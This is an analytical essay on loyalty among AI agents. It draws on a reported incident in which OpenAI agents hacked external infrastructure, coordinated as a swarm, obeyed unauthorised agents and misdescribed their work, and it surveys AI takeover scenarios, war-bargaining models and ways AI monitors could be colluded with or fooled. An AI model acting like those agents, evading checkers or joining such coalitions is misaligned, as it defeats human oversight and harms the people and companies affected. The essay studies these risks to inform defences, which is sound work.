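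Evidence from outside the test supports this. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki, dating back to May. Those agents also called themselves a swarm and discussed ways to cheat. If OpenAI's agents had been doing this elsewhere for weeks, their fellowship on the July board probably wasn't new. The habit also explains why agents obeyed assignments from strangers, since an agent that had learned to take instructions from a coordinator might also take them from one that nobody had authorised.

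It is harder to say whether training also taught them to sacrifice themselves. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a LessWrong post that calls its hypothesis bold, suggests that cooperative training did. A commenter replied that companies typically reward a model for its own answer. The answer depends on whether the developer rewarded each agent or the team, as with the two copies fixing each other's bugs. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the investigators' account.

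Habit and concern for others are compatible explanations, since training could have produced a real concern for whoever the agent works with. But if the cause is a habit of cooperating with any agent that posts a message, developers can start by changing that habit. OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that reward them for stopping when a task is broken. This might keep an agent from ignoring its scruples when another agent says "GO", but it might do less about agents that decide for themselves to help.

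### What the investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Nearly all the evidence therefore concerns one model that OpenAI never meant to release, in a test designed to make agents hack.

OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later ran models on the same kind of task with ChatGPT's instructions and software, their tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That result is about hacking, so it doesn't show how the agents would have treated one another under normal conditions.

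The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They know that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's misleading description of its own work was malicious. The researchers worry that it chose anecdotes that make the agents look kinder or better organised than they were, which would especially affect the evidence of altruism. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the best-known remarks are paraphrases.

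Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who see badly isolated software and exposed passwords. He notes that the messages and reasoning that might settle it are too numerous for people to read. The motives reported here support neither extreme. Exposed passwords don't explain why agents gave up their own chances, and most of the agents were trying to pass a test.

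GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so if it feels some loyalty to other agents, that loyalty could harm the investigation. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. Having another company's model read the same transcripts would guard against loyalty within a model family, which Cassel and colleagues found some signs of, but not against loyalty to AIs in general.

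## How does assumed loyalty among machines shape scenarios of AI turning on people?

Researchers have so far found little sign that AIs are loyal to AIs in general, but many stories about machines turning on people assume they are. We can see how much this assumption matters by asking what would be left of each main scenario if the machines felt no attachment to one another.

### Machines united against people

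The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play by Karel Čapek. Its robots are manufactured workers who look human and outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. An international organisation of robots declares man an enemy in a leaflet. It orders robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and return to work, and they obey.

Čapek traces this hostility to an attempt to make some robots more like people. Helena, the factory director's wife, persuaded a scientist to try it, hoping that the robots would then hate people less. "Nobody can hate man more than man," her husband tells her. The scientist altered only about one robot in a million, and one of these, Radius, leads the revolt. Much of the plot would work without any solidarity among the robots, because a few ambitious leaders could still command millions of workers who follow the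 orders in a leaflet. The robots' loyalty also extends beyond robots. They spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Skynet builds its own soldiers, and they can't choose which side they fight for. When the human resistance reprograms a Terminator, it fights for people. The story needs one AI that wants to avoid shutdown and controls a lot of weapons, but the machines don't have to care about each other.

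Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* predicts a war among people over whether to build machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than themselves. De Garis, a computer scientist who was trying to build artificial brains, expects people to split into "Cosmists", who see such machines as the next step in evolution, and "Terrans", who fear that the machines would exterminate people as pests. He expects the Terrans to strike first, because they would have no chance once the machines existed, and the war to kill billions. When he asks audiences whether humanity should build the machines despite the risk, they split roughly in half. Because the war could start before any of the machines existed, it doesn't depend on loyalty among them, only on enough people believing that the machines would turn on humanity.

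### One AI, or many copies of one

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both worried about a single AI, far more capable than anyone else, that pursues its goal without regard for people. If the argument for common instrumental goals is right, it would want resources and security whatever its final goal was, and people would be in the way. It would not need allies or any hatred of people, and it would dismantle another company's data centre as readily as a city. But it would need a very large lead, or other AIs could stop it, either for their own reasons or on people's behalf.

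If no AI is far enough ahead to take over alone, a takeover requires many AIs to act together, and the simplest candidates are copies of one model. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), criticises a takeover story by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra in which the name "Alex" sometimes means one copy of a model and sometimes all of them. He thinks this assumes that the copies would form a coalition, which the writer should have to explain. He says clever people could in principle defeat everyone else in a fight but don't try, because they don't think of themselves as a group and have little in common to fight for.

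Barnett also points out that conspirators have to reveal a plan to recruit for it. If each AI they approach has a 1% chance of reporting them and the AIs decide independently, conspirators who approach 100 AIs have a 37% chance of keeping the secret (0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 500 the chance is below 1%. If the AIs were copies that always reasoned alike, all of them would report the plan or none would, so the chance of exposure would stay at 1% however many the conspirators approached.

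Real copies don't always reason alike, so they would fall somewhere between these two cases. Their advantage as conspirators doesn't depend on affection for each other.

### A bargain between different AIs

AIs with different goals might join forces if they expected to gain from it. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that a coalition of AIs and their allies could seize most of the world's property and leave most people to die. But he argues that any group that expects to win could already try something similar. Working adults, for example, could kill all retirees and take their savings.

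Hanson thinks such seizures are rare mainly because people fear punishment, disapproval, and becoming victims of the next one, more than because they are kind. The fear of being next would be especially strong among AIs that had nothing in common except a wish for people's property. As in the earlier example of the revolt, an AI has little reason to help strangers win if they will then control everything it wants. AIs that were loyal to one another would have more reason to trust each other to keep the bargain.

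Another commenter, Nick K., replied that Barnett's argument assumes many of the AIs are reliably on people's side. If they aren't, the result could look much the same to us even if the AIs never unite.

### Failing together without a plan

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose control to AI. In the slower one, people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. Automated policing reduces reported crime, partly by suppressing complaints, and companies increase their profits by manipulating customers. Each system does what its training rewarded, while people gradually lose the ability to steer any of them. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that AIs would be so numerous, fast and expert that people might have to rely on other AIs even to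 understand them.

In his faster version, systems that want influence behave well as long as this earns them more responsibility. Eventually people depend so much on automation that they couldn't recover if it all failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disables some of the systems. The others no longer gain anything by behaving well, so they stop obeying.

A toy example shows how this can happen without any communication. Each of 100 systems would seize resources if people were too busy to stop it. One fails by accident. Another stops obeying once it sees one failure, another once it sees two, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. All 100 fail. If the system that waits for one failure waited for two instead, only the accident would occur, because every other system would be waiting for at least two failures. The two groups are almost equally untrustworthy,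 but one has a single failure and the other has 100.

People could therefore see very little trouble before a disaster. Christiano worries that if we handle small failures well, we may not get any medium-sized ones to warn us.

### A swarm inside an AI company

Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has since described how similar agents could go further. According to Platformer, she thinks the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside the AI company. In her scenario, agents hide copies of themselves on the company's computers and disable the systems meant to find them. They then draw in newer, more capable models and try to make them serve the swarm. As the company hands over more of its work, the swarm gains control of how later AIs are built. By then, governments and armies may depend on those AIs. In August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents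 would probably be capable of the first step, a hidden deployment, within six months.

Of the scenarios that researchers defend, this one relies most on AIs helping other AIs. The agents in July all wanted to pass the same test, so a newer model with different work would have no reason to join them. They could try to change its training so that it shared their goals, but they would probably find this as hard as developers do. Or the new model might habitually help any agent that asks. Loyalty to AIs would make recruiting easier, but so would loyalty to whoever one is working with, and the July attack gives better evidence for that second kind of loyalty.

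In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says the explanation is relatively mundane, and he thinks talk of swarms makes the agents sound scarier than they are. He may well be right about the agents in July, but that isn't much reassurance about Cotra's scenario, because ordinary programs that cooperate out of habit could also be hard to remove from a company's computers.

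Only Čapek's story starts from loyalty among machines, and most of the others would be unchanged without it.

| Scenario | What makes the machines act together | Without loyalty among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Čapek's revolt | Solidarity and obedience | A few leaders could still command the rest |
| Skynet | One system controls the others | Unchanged |
| De Garis's war | Nothing, because people fight people | Unchanged |
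| One indifferent AI | Nothing, because it acts alone | Unchanged |
| Copies of one model | Shared goals and similar reasoning | Unchanged if they really share goals |
| Bargain between different AIs | Each expects to gain | Harder, because partners can't trust one another |
| Christiano's failures | The same incentives and the same shock | Unchanged |
| Swarm inside a company | A shared task, habit or altered training | Harder to recruit newer models |

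### Why AIs and people might fight

Even if AIs did act together against people's interests, the two sides might still make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks why they might not. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are about as powerful as people. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

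Goldstein uses a standard model of war from political science. Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 1, a war would destroy 20% of them, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4, such as an equal split, to fighting. This is why most conflicts don't end in war.

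A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. If the AIs think they have a 70% chance and people put their own chance at 60%, the AIs will demand at least 0.56 of what is at stake and people at least 0.48, which adds up to 1.04. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, no war of this kind has ever happened, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile.

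Another cause of war is that AIs keep improving. Suppose people would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only 10% next year, and the winner would control the remaining 80% of resources in both years. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to people, or 1.12 over both years. If they make peace, the AIs can give them as little as 0.08 next year, because fighting would then be worth only that much. Even if the AIs gave people everything this year, people would get only 1.08. Both sides could do better if the AIs promised to be generous next year, but people would have no way to hold them to it. An agreement about off switches has a similar problem, because an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

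Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human armies often avoid targets such as cities and civilians because each side has its own to protect. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so neither side would know which limits the other would respect. In his example, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

Goldstein treats the AIs as one party throughout. He says his analysis applies to a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union of different AIs bound by agreements, because the structure of the conflict matters more than who is on each side. He suggests that different AIs might reach such agreements by starting with strikes, then pooling their money, voting online, paying for a police force to protect them, and launching cyberattacks on AIs that refused to comply. He says that badly coordinated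 AIs could still fight a guerrilla war.

AIs would not need to feel affection for each other to join together against people, but each would first have to decide that other AIs were better partners than people. Goldstein's model starts after that decision.

### If some AIs side with people

Suppose people and AIs each have 100 units of strength, and a side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the total. If the AIs stay united, they have a 50% chance. If AIs with 30 of those units join the people, the remaining AIs have 70 units against 130, and their chance falls to 35%. If winning is worth 0.8 to them and losing is worth 0, the expected value of fighting falls from 0.4 to 0.28, so they should accept a worse deal to avoid a fight.

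Having AI allies would also reduce the pressure on people to strike early. People would fear waiting because AIs improve much faster than people do, but if the AIs on their side improved as fast as the rebels, the odds wouldn't necessarily turn against them.

Divided AIs could also make war more likely, because neither side would know how many AIs might change sides, and the two could easily disagree about who would win. People would have to offer their AI allies something in return, and might end up depending on them heavily.

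Goldstein wants to keep AIs from uniting. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. His proposals include building AIs with very different designs, so that they find it harder to work together, and giving each AI a strong national identity and some legal rights, so that it identifies with an existing country.

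Čapek's factory director plans a crueller version of the same idea. His "National Robots" would come in different colours, speak different languages and hate robots from every other factory, so that humanity would be safe. The robots attack before he can start. Goldstein wants AIs to feel attached to a community that includes people, not to hate each other, but AIs with strong national loyalties could still make wars between countries worse.

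He also suggests creating a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that borders could limit a war. This is in tension with national identities for AIs, because a country of their own could give them the common cause they otherwise lack.

### Is fear of AI just hostility to outsiders?

Hanson is suspicious of the fear that AIs will turn on people. In his Quillette essay, he calls it "othering", which means singling out a group for exclusion and hostility because it seems dangerously different. He attributes it partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. He thinks companies will design AIs to think roughly as people do, because AIs have to fill jobs that people have done. Companies also test their AIs and pay for the mistakes the AIs make. He expects laws and competition to keep most AIs in line, as they do most people.

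Carlsmith restates Hanson's charge as an argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong, so he concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith replies that fear of someone different is sometimes justified. If Bob likes to murder people and is about to gain a lot of power, wanting to stop him isn't prejudice. Yudkowsky and others who worry about AIs are generally willing to care about AIs that can be happy, so their worry isn't mainly about what AIs are made of. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have human-like values because they will fit into the human economy. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people once AIs had most of the physical power.

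Hanson also argues that future humans, like AIs, will be very different from us. Values have changed greatly since ancient Greece, and he thinks reasoning had little to do with it. Carlsmith answers that if we expect our descendants to create a future we would find horrifying even after careful thought, this is a reason to exert more control over their values, not to worry less about AIs. But he admits that controlling future people's values makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks people who want to control AIs' values should feel some of the same discomfort.

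Carlsmith's reply deals well with the claim that fear of AI is mere prejudice, but it doesn't address Barnett's point that fearful people often picture outsiders as all alike and on the same side. Someone can have good reason to fear particular AIs and still be wrong to expect other AIs to join them.

### How people treat players labelled as AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured how people treat those they believe are AIs. They had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and nobody knew their own label.

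In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about £0.73 a round and those labelled as human about £0.88, a difference of about 18%.

| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £1.00 | £0.87 |
| Average earnings over all rounds | £0.88 | £0.73 |

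Players labelled as AI earned less than those labelled human. Smaller shares accounted for about 71% of the gap, and exclusion from deals accounted for the rest. Players labelled as AI earned less even when all three players agreed to the deal. When players had one opponent of each kind, those labelled human opened by offering 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled as AI made similar opening offers, as we would expect, because they were also people.

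The gap was almost twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human as when two were labelled AI. It was about the same whether the instructions described the AIs as acting for themselves or for a person, though Godazgar and colleagues couldn't quite rule out a modest difference. They also couldn't tell whether players thought AIs deserved less or expected them to accept less.

For now, this treatment mostly hurts people, because today's AIs usually bargain for someone else. But it might matter to AIs that had goals of their own and kept what they earned. In the revolt example, suppose an AI got half of what it wanted (0.5) under human rule, and a victory by rebels with similar goals was worth 0.8 to it. It would join them only if their chance of success was above 62.5%. If people gave it 18% less, or 0.41, that threshold would fall to about 51%. An AI that expected only 0.3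 from the rebels' victory would still refuse, so a gap of this size wouldn't unite AIs that wanted different things.

Treating all AIs very harshly could give them a shared interest in ending human control. If people gave every AI almost nothing because it was an AI, even AIs with nothing else in common would all gain from ending that control. Hanson similarly warns against enslaving AIs that might resent it, and thinks the main danger is that people will refuse them freedom out of fear. Goldstein compares the situation to ethnic conflict and worries that politicians will blame AIs for unemployment.

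Treating AIs fairly would remove that shared grievance, but it wouldn't satisfy an AI that wanted unlimited resources. So people could make AIs more likely to ally against them by being too hostile, but they could also trust an AI like Bob too much.

### What this means for AIs that check other AIs

Developers use AIs to grade, monitor and investigate other AIs, because there is far more work to check than people can read. If AIs were loyal to one another as a class, these checks would be nearly useless. Barnett argues that an AI trained to catch deception has no strong reason to join the deceiver, since it needn't think of itself as an AI fighting against humans. The experiments on loyalty mostly support him, but a checker can fail for other reasons.

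A checker may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose one checker misses 10% of bad actions. Adding a second checker whose mistakes are unrelated would cut that to 1%, but adding a copy that makes identical mistakes would leave it at 10%. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

A checker may also go easy on an AI it has worked with, as models did with trusted peers in the peer-preservation experiments. Developers can avoid this by using a checker with no record of past dealings with that AI.

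The AI being checked might also offer a bargain, perhaps to overlook each other's cheating. This is riskier when the AI doesn't know who will read its work. If three unrelated checkers each have a 70% chance of accepting, the chance that all three accept is only about 34%. If the checkers are three copies of one model, that chance could be close to 70%. Mixing models and assigning them at random should therefore help even if no AI is loyal to its own kind.

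Christiano argues that once influence-seeking AIs can outthink the systems meant to detect them, they can avoid detection and might even take those systems over. If the detection systems are themselves AIs, training may have given some of them the same desire for influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards those that are best at appearing trustworthy.

Developers can partly test for this by planting bad actions among real actions and counting how many the checkers miss. But a checker that recognises the planted cases could report only those, so a good score would show that it can find bad actions but not that it always reports them. So people still need to examine some of the work themselves.

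Using many kinds of AI makes a joint plan harder to organise, but it gives less protection against the failures Christiano describes, in which very different systems stop working properly in response to the same shock. To survive such a failure, people would need to be able to run essential services without the machines. Christiano thinks this would take a large, deliberate effort that might be very expensive.
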